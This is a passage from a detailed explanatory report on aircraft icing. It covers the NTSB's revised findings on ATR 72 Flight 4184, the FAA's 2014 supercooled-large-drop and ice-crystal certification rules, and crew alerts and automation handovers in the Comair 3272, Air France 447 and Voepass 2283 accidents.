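The original probable cause began with ATR's failure to tell operators everything it already knew about the effects of freezing precipitation. It then listed the DGAC's poor oversight and its failure to pass information to the FAA. The revised probable cause is the loss of control after a sudden aileron hinge moment reversal. It states that a ridge of ice had formed behind the boots while the aeroplane was holding in drops whose size and water content exceeded the icing envelope. It also states that the aeroplane was "susceptible to this loss of control" and that the crew could not recover.

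The NTSB now lists five contributing factors:

- the DGAC's poor oversight of the ATR 42 and 72, and its failure to act to keep them safe in icing;
- the DGAC's failure to give the FAA timely information from the earlier incidents;
- the FAA's failure to ensure that its certification rules, operating rules and published guidance accounted for icing beyond Appendix C;
- the FAA's inadequate oversight of the two aeroplanes;
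- ATR's inadequate response to the repeated ATR 42 upsets, which should have prompted more research and better manuals and training.

The NTSB's main concession concerned what ATR and the DGAC had known. It said its findings did not imply that they had foreseen the precise circumstances of Roselawn, and it withdrew the statements that their failures "led directly to this accident". It also replaced its statement that ATR had enough information to modify the aeroplane or warn pilots properly with one that further investigation would have been prudent. It was now criticising ATR for failing to seek knowledge rather than for withholding it.

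The NTSB granted only some of ATR's requests. It declined to begin the probable cause with the failure to recover the aeroplane, or to say there that no aeroplane was certified for such conditions. It also refused to blame the crew, although it deleted its finding that their conversations with a flight attendant had played no part in the accident. It kept its view that a sterile cockpit would probably have reduced distractions.

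The NTSB conceded that no international agreement had required the DGAC to send the FAA any analyses of incidents that led to no mandatory action. It still counted the DGAC's failure to send them as a contributing factor, and treated the missing requirement as a weakness in the agreement. It had recommended that the FAA collect manufacturers' analyses itself. The FAA replied that it would have to review thousands of reports and lacked the resources.

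### What the certification review asked

A week after the crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to review the certification of the ATR 42 and 72. A joint team of FAA and DGAC specialists reported in September 1995 that both aeroplanes met the icing rules. Bouvier quotes the report at length because it supported ATR on several points. In stall tests with Appendix C ice shapes, the ailerons moved slightly by themselves, but only at or beyond the angle of attack at which the stick pusher acted, and the team considered this normal.

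The team did not specifically analyse the ATR 42's aileron data. Its ailerons needed more force on the control wheel than the ATR 72's, so the team considered uncommanded movement less likely. Yet all five earlier incidents had involved the ATR 42. The team concluded that these incidents gave no evidence of a problem in any icing conditions for which the ATR 72 was certified.

That conclusion may be correct, but the incidents could not have contradicted it because they had happened outside Appendix C. The NTSB therefore gave the conclusion little weight in deciding whether ATR and the regulators had done enough to keep the aeroplane safe in service.

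Checking whether the aeroplane met Appendix C also could not show how much margin it had in larger drops, or whether extending the flaps reduced that margin. The tanker tests gave part of the answer. According to the French comments that the NTSB published, the ATR 72 still handled normally in drops of up to 70 microns, so the trouble began somewhere above that size. The check also could not show whether a crew would know that they had left the envelope. The review team acknowledged that pilots had few ways to tell, and that freezing drizzle might be more common than people had believed.

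## The supercooled large drop rules written after the crash

Regulators dealt with the ATR within months but took 20 years to change the rules for new designs. Lopez and Learmount reported in *Flight International* that US operators of the ATR 42 and 72 had to install larger de-icing boots. The FAA also issued airworthiness directives (binding orders to change an aircraft or how crews operate it) for aeroplanes with boots and unpowered roll controls. The directives included instructions for recognising and leaving severe icing, and prohibited long periods in icing with the flaps extended, as in a hold. Crews who had already extended the flaps were advised to leave them out until the ice had gone.

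The FAA also wanted to know whether other turboprops had the same weakness. Manufacturers fixed one-inch quarter-round strips to the wing ahead of one aileron and measured the force on the control wheel against the 60-pound limit. Putting a strip on only one side made the test harsh because it unbalanced the ailerons. But it was still only a screening test, in which the strip simulated ice of an assumed shape and position and the pilots knew it was there. Flight 4184 had also required about 60 pounds of force, so an aeroplane that passed narrowly might still have surprised an airline crew.

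Lopez quotes Anthony Broderick, then the FAA's head of regulation and certification, as saying the agency would change its certification rules if the tests found more defects.

### Twenty years to a rule

In July 1996 the NTSB (1996) urged the FAA to expand its icing criteria and tests. It asked for an envelope that included, as necessary, freezing drizzle, freezing rain and mixtures of water and ice crystals. It also asked the FAA to ensure that manufacturers tested aeroplanes in all the conditions crews are allowed to fly them in, or otherwise showed that they were safe there. If a manufacturer could not do so, the FAA was to prohibit flight in those conditions and give crews a way to tell when they had exceeded the limits.

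The request for a wider envelope replaced two recommendations from 1981. According to the findings listed in NTSB (2022), the crash might not have happened if the FAA had acted more positively on the NTSB's 1981 icing recommendations.

In December 1997 the FAA gave the problem to its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which industry and other outside groups help to draft rules. According to the FAA's final rule, *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014), the committee's ice protection working group had to define the large drop conditions, consider whether ice crystals also needed a definition, and devise requirements for aeroplanes either to operate in these conditions or to survive long enough to leave them.

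*Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing*, by Hood and Douglas of Boeing, reports that the group submitted its report on large drops in December 2005. The FAA proposed a rule on 29 June 2010 and received comments from 31 organisations and individuals. It published the final rule on 4 November 2014, 20 years and four days after the crash.

The final rule gives no single reason for the delay, but it suggests several. Nobody could write a limit for freezing drizzle until researchers had measured enough of it. Manufacturers also wanted reliable test methods first, and Boeing said the FAA and NASA had planned to have the methods and the rule ready together. The working group spent part of 2008 and 2009 reviewing those methods at the industry's request. Its members never agreed on which aeroplanes the rule should cover, and the FAA widened the project to include engines and ice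 crystals.

The need for measurements explains the delay up to 2009 better than it explains the delay over the next five years. The NTSB and two private citizens told the FAA they were disappointed by how long the rule had taken. While that rule was pending, the agency issued separate rules in 2009 and 2011 to make sure crews turned on their ice protection in time, but these did not extend the envelope.

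### Measuring freezing drizzle and freezing rain

The new envelope, Appendix O, is based mainly on research flights by Environment Canada and NASA. Hood and Douglas report that the flights spent about 400 hours in icing, which the researchers divided into 48,301 observations of 30 seconds each. Only 2,444 of these, about 5%, were usable. Many of the others contained ice crystals, which distort measurements of drop size. The part of the envelope with median drop diameters above 40 microns was based on 640 observations.

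Some members of the public objected that this was too little data and that the FAA had disregarded measurements by the University of Wyoming. The FAA replied that it had considered all the historical research flights, but that the Wyoming aircraft lacked the imaging probes needed to distinguish drops from ice particles. It therefore took its water content limits from the Environment Canada and NASA data. It also said its data were statistically similar to those behind Appendix C, but this is a modest standard because that envelope was based on few winters of flying.

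eCFR's *Appendix O to Part 25* classes conditions by their largest drops, with 500 microns as the boundary between freezing drizzle and freezing rain. Both kinds also contain many small drops, so the appendix has two distributions of drop size for each, one with a median below 40 microns and one with a median above it. The figures below come from FAA's *Compliance of Transport Category Airplanes with Certification Requirements for Flight in Icing* (2014), which divides each distribution into ten ranges, and from the appendix itself.

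| | Drizzle, smaller median | Drizzle, larger median | Rain, smaller median | Rain, larger median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median drop diameter, microns | 20 | 106 | 19 | 526 |
| Diameter exceeded by a tenth of the water, microns | 66 | 309 | 718 | 1,129 |
| Highest altitude, feet | 22,000 | 22,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Lowest temperature | −25 °C | −25 °C | −13 °C | −13 °C |

The median drop diameter in the third column is 19 microns, close to the 20 microns that engineers conventionally use to calculate ice growth under Appendix C, so the median alone would make these conditions look like ordinary cloud. Yet a tenth of the water is in drops wider than 0.7 millimetres, which can strike far behind the leading edge. Appendix C calculations often treat all the drops as having the median diameter, which here would leave out the large drops that caused the trouble at Roselawn.

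As in Appendix C, the limits on water content are averages over 17.4 nautical miles. The FAA chose that distance because designers already knew it, and it claimed no scientific basis for the choice. For a distance of H nautical miles, engineers multiply the limit by

S = 1.266 − 0.213 log₁₀(H).

This formula gives a factor of 1 at the standard distance and 0.84 at 100 miles, where the Appendix C factor is 0.46. The FAA describes the two factors as the same in its guidance, but the regulation's formula is much more severe over long distances.

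Appendix O may still not cover the wettest parts of the cloud at Roselawn. Commenters pointed out that the proposed version included no water content above 0.45 grams per cubic metre, and the FAA then lowered some of the limits. The formula that adjusts water content for distance would raise 0.45 to only 0.57 over one nautical mile. The NTSB's rough estimate for Flight 4184 approached 1 gram per cubic metre at times, which is a reason not to assume that the new envelope covers the worst icing conditions that can occur.

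### Three ways to comply

The new § 25.1420 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Supercooled large drop icing conditions*, lets manufacturers choose to show that an aeroplane can detect Appendix O conditions and leave safely, that it can operate in a stated portion of them, or that it can operate in all of them.

The *detect and exit* option requires a way to detect large drops, which may be an instrument or a visual sign that tests have linked to ice on the wing. After detection, the aeroplane must be able to fly safely while it leaves all icing conditions, including ordinary Appendix C cloud. The manufacturer must still study large drop ice, because the aeroplane will have collected some by the time the crew react.

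eCFR specifies how much ice engineers must assume. They start with the ice from earlier flight in approved conditions, then add what builds up before detection and during another two minutes while the crew arrange their exit with air traffic control. Finally, they add the ice from crossing 17.4 nautical miles of the worst Appendix O conditions and 17.4 of Appendix C layer cloud. If the crew were flying at 175 knots, each crossing would take about six minutes.

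If the crew need three minutes to detect the drops, the aeroplane spends 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 minutes in large drops, followed by six in ordinary cloud. If detection takes 20 minutes, the time in large drops rises to 28 minutes. For a hold, engineers need not assume more than 45 minutes of exposure in total. One commenter wanted the FAA to set the detection time, but the agency let each manufacturer propose one. If a manufacturer's figure is too short, the test ice would be too thin, and the aeroplane could pass with less ice than it would collect in real flight.

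The airplane must also be able to leave the icing conditions from close to the ground. For landing, engineers assume that the crew abandon the approach at 200 feet and climb out through both kinds of cloud with the ice the airplane has already collected.

A manufacturer can instead seek approval for a portion of Appendix O, such as freezing drizzle alone, or for certain phases of flight. The aeroplane must be able to operate safely in that portion, and there must be a way to detect when conditions exceed it so that the aeroplane can safely leave all icing conditions. But the FAA warned in its guidance that a 2009 review had found no technology that could distinguish freezing drizzle from freezing rain in flight. Partial approval may therefore depend on the limit that crews find hardest to recognise.

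To get an aeroplane approved for all of Appendix O, its manufacturer must show that it flies safely with the ice from a 45-minute hold in those conditions. The tests must also cover ice from take-off, approach, landing and a go-around. This option is the most demanding for the designers but the easiest for the crew, because the aeroplane needs no means of detecting large drops and its manual has no special instructions for leaving them.

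Under all three options, manufacturers must analyse the ice protection and check the analysis with one or more of the test methods already used for Appendix C. They do not have to make test flights in natural large drop icing, which the working group considered too difficult to require. The FAA said such flights might still be necessary for approval to fly in all Appendix O conditions until other methods improved.

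### Weight, cost and the aeroplanes left out

Section 25.1420 applies to new designs whose manufacturers seek icing approval, if the maximum take-off weight is below 60,000 pounds or the flight controls are *reversible*. In a reversible system, like the ATR 72's, air forces on a control surface can travel back to the pilot's controls. A new aeroplane like the ATR 72 would meet both conditions, but an airliner of 60,000 pounds or more with fully powered controls would be exempt.

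Most of the working group opposed an exemption based on weight. The NTSB, the pilots' union, the European and Canadian regulators, Bombardier and Gulfstream also questioned the technical case for it. Opponents argued that the size of the wing and control surfaces affects sensitivity to ice, and that aeroplanes of the same weight can have wings and control surfaces of different sizes. Boeing, Airbus and two trade associations supported the exemption because no aeroplane of 60,000 pounds or more had had an accident or incident linked to large drops.

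The FAA agreed that those design features mattered but kept the exemption for heavier aeroplanes. Given their clean record, it calculated that covering them would cost more than it saved. It could still set special conditions for a large aeroplane with an unusual design. The exemption therefore uses weight as a proxy for a clean service record, which will work only as long as heavy aeroplanes resemble the ones with that record. The FAA's reasoning is also somewhat inconsistent, because elsewhere in the rule it declined to limit the whole package to small transports, believing that medium and large aeroplanes were at risk from large drops too.

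The agency's estimates for the whole package, including engines and ice crystals, were:

| 2012 dollars | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | $583 million | $61 million |
| Present value at 7% a year | $127 million | $42 million |

Discounting cuts the benefits much more than the costs because manufacturers pay for certification at the start, while the accidents avoided are spread over the years the aeroplanes fly. The FAA valued each death avoided at $9.1 million, so preventing seven deaths would cover the undiscounted cost. At that value, the 68 deaths on Flight 4184 come to $619 million, more than the total undiscounted benefit. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the expected frequency of such accidents, which is hard to judge from so few accidents.

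The costs are also uncertain. Boeing and Bombardier said that icing tunnels, tankers and computer programs could not yet reproduce much of Appendix O. Boeing predicted that manufacturers would have to make very cautious assumptions, build new tunnels or spend a long time searching for rare weather, and that this would cost more than the FAA had estimated. The FAA raised its estimate but maintained that existing methods and engineering judgment were sufficient, though it conceded that few validated tools existed for freezing rain.

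The rule also left out aeroplanes already in service. The NTSB wanted it to cover every existing aeroplane with de-icing boots and icing approval. The FAA replied that new airworthiness standards are meant to improve future designs, and that it corrects unsafe conditions in existing aircraft through airworthiness directives, as it had after Roselawn. Older and newer turboprops may therefore fly in the same freezing drizzle under different standards for decades.

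### Ice crystals

The 2014 package also included an envelope for ice crystals, alone or mixed with supercooled water, as found in deep storm clouds. Crystals tend to bounce off a cold wing, but they can build up inside an engine or block the probes that measure airspeed. The FAA put this envelope in Appendix D to Part 33, the rules for engines. It applies to the engines, airspeed sensors and angle-of-attack sensors on transport aeroplanes of every weight.

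The FAA first proposed a narrower range of conditions for the airspeed probes. European regulators replied that this range would not cover known failures, and manufacturers pointed to the probe failures that French investigators had described after the loss of Air France Flight 447. The FAA then required the probes to work throughout the full ice crystal envelope. That envelope came from a theoretical model of the atmosphere, and research flights to check it were still under way when the rule took effect.

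Goodrich, a sensor manufacturer, asked for a detect-and-exit option here too. The FAA refused because it did not believe crews could detect the ice crystals early enough to leave before the engine suffered damage. Crystals can clog the air temperature probe and cause a false reading, which could serve as a warning. But in the recorded cases, many engines lost power soon after the false reading, before a pilot could have acted, and in others there was no false reading.

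The rules treated large drops and ice crystals differently because the danger develops at different speeds. Detect-and-exit is a reasonable basis for approval only if the aeroplane can tolerate the conditions for longer than the crew need to notice and leave them. For engines in ice crystals, the FAA required manufacturers to show that the engine would keep working. Because test facilities were scarce, manufacturers could do this by comparing a new engine with earlier ones that had experienced problems.

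### Finding 14 and the value of a good record

The NTSB's Finding 14 goes further than the 2014 rule. Under it, no aeroplane should be approved for icing more severe than it met in certification tests, unless the manufacturer can show in some other way that flight in those conditions is safe. The FAA considers it infeasible to design for the worst case, and its envelopes reflect this. Even the water contents in Appendix O are 99th-percentile estimates, according to Hood and Douglas.

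These positions are closer than they look. The NTSB asked regulators not to authorise flight in conditions that nobody had shown to be safe. Regulators could do this by prohibiting such flight, without requiring manufacturers to build aeroplanes for the worst icing in nature. But crews can obey a prohibition only if they can tell when it applies. Detect and exit meets most of the NTSB's concern for the aeroplanes that § 25.1420 covers, because it combines a restriction with a means of noticing the limit and a tested way to leave the icing conditions.

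The disagreement remains for the exempt airliners. They may enter freezing drizzle without any large drop test of the airframe, on the grounds that similar airliners have flown in it safely. Whether this satisfies finding 14 depends on whether a service record counts as a demonstration.

European regulators accept a service record as evidence, but they ask for a more explicit argument. Hood and Douglas report that Europe does not exempt aeroplanes by weight. Manufacturers there can use *comparative analysis* to show that a new aeroplane is similar to a fleet that has made at least two million flights without an accident or serious incident in large drop icing. The FAA does not offer this method.

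Two million flights without a loss are limited evidence that a fleet is safe in large drops, because most flights never meet them. With that record, we can be about 95% confident that the fleet's true loss rate is below 3 in two million flights, or 1.5 per million. But if only one flight in 1,000 met large drops (an invented figure), the fleet would have had just 2,000 encounters. The same calculation would then show only that fewer than about 1 encounter in 670 ends in a loss. Many airliner fleets have flown far more than the minimum, which strengthens the case for them.

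The record must also come from a similar aeroplane. A new airliner with a conventional wing, heated leading edges and powered controls has plausible predecessors, but Hood and Douglas point out that a blended wing body, in which the wing and fuselage merge, does not. A manufacturer with a small fleet may not reach two million flights even if its aeroplanes have never had a problem. Comparative analysis therefore makes it easiest to approve the designs regulators already know most about.

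### Test methods a decade later

Hood and Douglas, whose latest sources date from 2025, say that more than ten years after Appendix O was adopted, no aeroplane had shown direct compliance with it. They work for a manufacturer that wants a less demanding route to approval, so their judgment of what is practical calls for some caution. But they draw on research by NASA and European projects, and they thank specialists from the FAA, NASA, Airbus and ATR for contributing.

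Current computer programs predict such severe ice on large airliners in supercooled large drops that one would expect accidents, yet no large transport is known to have lost control in these conditions. The programs may exaggerate the ice, for instance by leaving out how it erodes and breaks off. Alternatively, powered controls and heated wings may cope with it, or the margins from Appendix C certification may be large enough. Engineers cannot tell which explanation is right without measurements of large drop ice on big aeroplanes. If powered controls and heated wings explain the safety record, the exemption is well founded, but engineers could learn little from it about an aeroplane without those features.

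Large supercooled drops are hard to reproduce in icing tunnels. They fall towards the tunnel floor, lag behind the air and may still be 10 °C warmer than the air when they reach the model. By one estimate, a tunnel would need a narrowing section about 175 metres long to solve these problems for freezing drizzle alone. Attempts to improve freezing drizzle at six tunnels in the European project ICE GENESIS made progress at only one. At median diameters above 40 microns, some tunnels produce up to four times as much water as the Appendix O maximum.

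Flight tests can't easily make up for this. The US Air Force tanker that reproduced freezing drizzle for the Roselawn investigation is retired and has no known replacement. Even that tanker could not produce the full range of large-drop conditions. Natural large drops are rare, and a manufacturer that relied on finding them would have spent billions on the design before learning how its aeroplane behaved in them.

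Detection has improved more for drizzle than for rain. The European project SENS4ICE flew several new detectors, but not in freezing rain. Where the drop sizes of Appendix C and Appendix O overlap, a detector has no clear boundary to find. During the rulemaking, one commenter warned that pilots would be left to make a scientific finding about the cloud. The FAA answered that manufacturers would have to prove during certification that crews could tell. According to Hood and Douglas, manufacturers still have no viable way to prove this.

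They also object that detect and exit could cause many diversions at once during a winter storm over a busy airport. New airliners would have to leave all icing whenever they detected large drops, while older aeroplanes continued to land. Some of the diverted aeroplanes might then carry ice for longer than if they had landed immediately. This is a fair criticism of requiring an exit in every case, but a weaker one of requiring detection, since a crew who know about the drops can still decide that landing is the safest way out.

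Manufacturers have proposed simpler alternatives, such as standard ice shapes that everyone could use until the predictions improve, and a holding time based on real operations instead of the 45 minutes. As of August 2026, Appendix O still had the text the FAA adopted in 2014. A new turboprop below 60,000 pounds cannot use the American exemption, and comparative analysis is available only in Europe. To get US approval for flight in icing, its manufacturer would therefore have to comply directly, which nobody had yet done, according to Hood and Douglas. Few manufacturers have launched new types since 2014, so the absence of approvals does not prove that the rule is impossible to meet.

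## Recognising and leaving conditions outside the envelope

Crews of turboprops already in service needed guidance before the icing envelope could be widened, so in 1996 the FAA used airworthiness directives to tell them how to recognise that they had left the existing envelope and what to do next. The directives covered 27 models with de-icing boots and unpowered roll controls, including the ATR 42 and 72.

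### What the 1996 directives asked of crews

The directives concern "severe icing", meaning icing that exceeds the capabilities of the ice protection equipment. The FAA preferred this term to "freezing drizzle" or "supercooled large drops" because airline pilots already used it. Crews had no instrument for measuring drops, so the directives gave them three signs to look for:

- unusually extensive ice on parts of the airframe that don't normally collect it;
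- ice on the wing behind the protected area;
- ice further back than usual on the propeller spinner, the cone at the propeller's hub.

These cues need no new equipment, and § 25.1420 later accepted visual cues as a way for new designs to detect large drops. But a cue appears only after ice has formed, and by then the aeroplane may be carrying ice that its boots cannot remove. The cues are also easy to miss. The FAA says that crews of high-wing aeroplanes may be able to see ice behind the boots, but the pilots of Flight 4184, who were flying a high-wing ATR 72, probably could not see their ridge of ice. A crew that sees none of the three cues therefore has only weak evidence that it is still inside the envelope.

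When any of the cues was present, crews had to stop using the autopilot, because it could mask the effects of ice as it had on Flight 4184. If ice reduces the lift on one wing, an autopilot holding the wings level adds a little more aileron and the aeroplane flies on as before. When the autopilot disconnects, the pilot may have to apply an unexpected force to the controls. The directives therefore told pilots to hold the wheel firmly while disconnecting the autopilot and to avoid abrupt manoeuvres afterwards.

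The directives' limits on using flaps in icing addressed the way the ridge had formed on Flight 4184.

The directives also gave procedures for leaving severe icing, but other rules were less clear that pilots had to leave. One operating rule prohibited flight into known or forecast severe icing "except for" aeroplanes with approved ice protection, so pilots of those aeroplanes could read it as permission to fly into severe icing. The NTSB objected to this wording. At the end of 2007, more than a decade after the directives, the FAA revised its guidance for pilots to state that severe icing requires an immediate exit and that even aeroplanes approved for icing should not fly into it.

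### Inferring ice from lost speed

Later ATRs have more equipment to help crews notice ice. CENIPA, Brazil's air accident investigator, describes this equipment in its final report of 23 July 2026 on Voepass Flight 2283, an ATR 72-500 that crashed in 2024. Like the aircraft on Flight 4184, this one had an ice probe outside the captain's window and a vibrating detector under the left wing. The probe is meant to be the last part of the aeroplane to lose its ice, so pilots can tell from it when the ice has gone.

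The ice detector can miss ice that builds up slowly. After each detection, a heater runs for seven seconds to clear the sensor, and a new 60-second cycle begins. If too little ice forms during that cycle to trigger the sensor, the detector's amber light goes out, although ice may still be building up on unheated parts of the aeroplane. ATR's operating manual warns crews about this.

The Aircraft Performance Monitoring system, or APM, looks for the effects of ice instead. After starting the engines, the pilots enter the take-off weight, and the system subtracts the fuel burned as the flight goes on. It calculates how much drag a clean aeroplane of that weight should have and compares this with the drag it infers from the flight and engine data. On Flight 2283, it had three alerts for use in cruise:

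| Alert | Drag above expected | Speed | What the pilots see and hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRUISE SPEED LOW | About 10% | At least 10 knots below expected | Blue message |
| DEGRADED PERF | 22% or 28% | 15 to 20 knots below expected | Amber message and a chime |
| INCREASE SPEED | At least 22% | Less than 10 knots above the icing minimum | Flashing amber message and a chime |

The icing minimum is the lowest speed for gentle manoeuvring in icing with the flaps retracted. Pilots mark it on their airspeed indicators with a red pointer before departure.

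A drag monitor works regardless of drop size, and it may reveal ice the detector has missed. But it can only warn of ice that slows the aeroplane. Flight 4184 had lost very little speed before its ailerons moved, so an APM would probably have given that crew no useful warning. CENIPA also notes that the alerts cannot show how severe the surrounding icing is.

Even with this equipment, an aeroplane can crash because no signal shows that it has crossed a limit, because the crew do not act on a signal, or because the automation hands over control when the crew have too little time to understand what is wrong and recover. Investigators need to separate these failures because the remedies differ. For example, a better ice detector would not help a crew who received a warning and ignored it.

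### Comair 3272 and ice too thin to notice

Comair Flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop, was approaching Detroit on 9 January 1997 when it rolled without command from the pilots and dived into the ground, killing all 29 people on board. According to the FAA, the NTSB found that ice on the wings, together with low airspeed and retracted flaps, led to a loss of control after the autopilot disconnected automatically.

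The EMB-120 had passed the post-Roselawn checks for the effects of an ice ridge behind the de-icing boots. In a presentation for Embraer, Machado (2011) says regulators had required the company to assess the aeroplane's roll behaviour in large drops. The FAA reports that the EMB-120 flew behind the US Air Force icing tanker, and that every model in its fleet review stayed within the 60-pound limit on wheel force.

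The NTSB's 1998 report on Comair 3272 describes a different hazard. It concluded that a thin, rough layer of ice had probably built up on the boots themselves, and that the pilots might not have been able to see it. Such a layer may not produce any of the three cues in the 1996 directives, because it forms where ice normally forms. Testing the thickest predicted ice may not reveal the danger either, because a thin, rough layer can also cause an early stall.

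The NTSB thought that Comair 3272 had probably met icing conditions within the certification limits of Appendix C, conditions at the lower end of the large drop range, or both. The accident is therefore not a clear second case of an aeroplane leaving its icing envelope, because the aeroplane may still have been inside it. If so, even a perfect detector for large drops would have given no warning. The NTSB named the FAA's inadequate icing certification standards as a main part of the probable cause, along with the FAA's failure to require adequate minimum speeds for icing.

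The autopilot made the missing signal worse by continuing to fly as the aeroplane slowed and its left bank steepened. It disconnected only when the bank passed 45 degrees. The pilots had felt none of the forces it had been countering, and they then had to recover an aeroplane that was already close to a stall and rolling further.

### Air France 447 and a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. All 228 people on board died. Pitot probes are tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air, which the aircraft's computers use to calculate airspeed.

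The probes had met the certification standard, but it did not cover the ice crystals that the flight encountered. France's BEA concluded that the test criteria did not represent conditions at high altitude. The criteria were based on supercooled water of the kind in Appendix C, whose altitude ranges end at 30,000 feet. The equipment at Roselawn had also passed its tests and then encountered a form of ice that they did not cover, but on this flight the ice disabled a sensor and left the wings largely unaffected.

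The computers detected the problem within seconds, because the airspeed readings no longer agreed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls reverted to a mode without the usual stall protection. There was a good reason for each change, since a protection that relies on a false airspeed could push the nose down when nothing is wrong. Together, however, the changes meant that the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, without that protection.

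The aeroplane was still in nearly level flight when the crew took over, and the readings became valid again after about a minute. Keeping the existing thrust and a suitable nose angle would probably have kept the aeroplane flying safely until then. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up and the aeroplane climbed. The stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The crew never recovered from the stall, and the aeroplane hit the sea about four and a half minutes after they took over.

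The stall warning also became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the wing was still deeply stalled. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could make the readings valid again and restart the warning.

A handover can be too late even if the automation disconnects as soon as it detects a fault. The computers on Flight 447 could not have disconnected much earlier, because the probes had been working until then. But the crew had no time to prepare for the change, and they did not work out what was happening in the minutes that remained. A clearer picture of the aeroplane's state, or practice in flying by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed, would probably have helped them more than a few extra seconds.

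### Voepass 2283 and the alerts that brought no action

The crew of Voepass Flight 2283 had far more warning. On 9 August 2024 they took off from Cascavel in southern Brazil for Guarulhos, near São Paulo. Their flight papers included a forecast of severe icing between about 12,000 and 21,000 feet, and their planned cruising level was 17,000 feet. Brazilian rules prohibited the airline from dispatching an aeroplane into forecast icing that could affect its safety. CENIPA found that neither the airline's dispatchers nor the pilots had questioned the plan, and that such weather had occurred in the region before.

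The aeroplane's de-icing boots had a fault that first appeared three flights earlier. The pilots on that flight told maintenance staff about it but did not write it in the technical log. The crew of the next flight saw the fault and did not log it either. Under the airline's minimum equipment list, which states what may be broken at departure, the aeroplane could fly with failed boots only if it stayed out of known or forecast icing. A log entry would therefore have ruled out the planned route at 17,000 feet. Without one, the paperwork allowed the aeroplane to fly in conditions its equipment could not handle.

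The accident crew had also flown the previous leg, on which they received the DEGRADED PERF and INCREASE SPEED alerts together, asked to descend because of ice, and went from 16,000 feet to 14,000. The alerts cleared after about two and a half minutes. The crew then stayed in icing with the boots failing for most of the flight and made no log entry. They had seen that descending could restore the speed, but they may also have learned that an aeroplane could show both alerts and still arrive safely.

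On the way back, the ice detector's light came on at about 13,000 feet. The crew switched the boots on seven seconds later. A fault appeared after another 39 seconds, and they switched the boots off. The first officer said they had not logged the failure and would have to fly at 11,000 feet to avoid icing. The captain did not reply. Under the checklist for this fault, they should have left icing conditions, but they continued climbing to 17,000 feet.

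During the flight, the APM gave eight CRUISE SPEED LOW advisories. The first two came while the detector was also registering ice. The next five came during about 41 minutes when the detector registered none, possibly because ice was building too slowly to trigger it. A second, independent monitor is meant to catch what the first misses, and according to CENIPA's analysis the APM worked as designed. The cockpit recording contains no comment on any of the advisories.

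The detector then registered ice three more times. The first officer said he had forgotten to turn on the boots, and the captain replied that all the systems were on, but only the electrical heating was running. CENIPA describes three occasions during the flight when the crew switched the boots on and then off again, for a total of about three minutes.

The table shows the last two and a half minutes before the stall warning, and the seconds after it.

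| Time from stall warning | Event |
|---|---|
| −2 min 27 s | Eighth CRUISE SPEED LOW, at 191 knots and with 16.5% extra drag |
| −2 min 11 s | New boot fault; crew switch the boots off nine seconds later |
| −1 min 42 s | DEGRADED PERF, at 185 knots and with 27% extra drag |
| −1 min 4 s | First officer remarks on "quite a lot of ice" and switches the boots on |
| −36 s | Controller clears the flight to turn, still at 17,000 feet |
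| −13 s | INCREASE SPEED, at 171 knots and with 44% extra drag |
| −9 s | Crew switch the boots off |
| 0 | Stick shaker activates and the autopilot disconnects |
| +13 s | Angle of attack reaches about 60 degrees; recovery is no longer possible |

As the speed fell, the controller held the flight at 17,000 feet because of another aeroplane below. The pilots accepted this and continued preparing for arrival. They could have declared an emergency or insisted on descending. A weather balloon had measured the freezing level at about 12,000 feet that morning. Descending at 1,500 feet per minute, as they had on the previous flight, the pilots could have reached that level in a little over three minutes, and their speed would have begun to rise well before that.

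Meanwhile, the autopilot was holding altitude by raising the nose and trimming the aeroplane to keep it there. Engine power did not change. When the stick shaker activated and the autopilot disconnected, the ailerons moved back towards neutral and the aeroplane rolled out of its right turn and over to the left. The left wing stalled. Both pilots had been trained to push on the controls, but they pulled back, as the crew of Flight 4184 had done. The stick pusher lowered the nose, but the first officer pulled against it hard enough to disconnect the left and right elevators from each other.

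The rudder then swung almost to its right stop. CENIPA could not determine whether the pilots had pushed the pedals or ice had reversed the air forces on the rudder. It found no sign of the aileron reversal that had overturned Flight 4184. The aeroplane went into a flat spin and crashed in Vinhedo, killing all 62 people on board.

The accident ended with a late handover, but the crew had received signals for more than an hour beforehand. Ending the masking earlier would have helped only if they had responded. The severe icing procedure required them to disconnect the autopilot, but they never began the procedure.

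### Which limit the Voepass flight had crossed

CENIPA says that the severe icing exceeded the aeroplane's certified envelope, so nobody could guarantee that the stick shaker and stick pusher would act at suitable angles of attack. Their thresholds for cruising in icing on this aeroplane were 11.2 and 15.3 degrees.

That finding combines two kinds of limit. One is the Appendix C envelope, which is also used in the European ice-protection rule reproduced in EASA's *CS 25.1411 General*. The other is the condition in the ATR's flight manual that the required equipment be working for the icing approval to apply. Flight 2283's boots were failing, so it was outside that approval even in ordinary icing cloud.

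This makes it harder to infer the size of the drops from the accident. A wing with its de-icing boots off will keep collecting ice in Appendix C cloud, so the 44% rise in drag does not show that the drops were larger than Appendix C allows. Forecasts and balloon readings can show that severe icing is likely, but they do not measure drop size either. The evidence is very strong that the aeroplane was operating outside its approval, but weaker that freezing drizzle or freezing rain was the reason.

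### Why the alerts were easy to ignore

CENIPA gives two main explanations for the pilots' silence. One is that they were absorbed in other tasks and in a conversation about the captain's personal problems, and may not have noticed visible and audible alerts (inattentional blindness and deafness). The other is that pilots at Voepass had grown used to the alerts.

Broader evidence supports the second explanation. According to iG, a Brazilian news site, the investigators analysed more than 123,000 flights, including 15,365 by Voepass. CENIPA found that the alerts were more common at Voepass than at other operators, and that other Voepass crews had also failed to respond to them. The airline often flew its ATRs so high that they could not reach the expected cruising speed. They were already at least 10 knots slow, so a small rise in drag was enough to trigger CRUISE SPEED LOW. The advisory was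 correct under its own rules, but for these pilots it had become a normal part of cruising.

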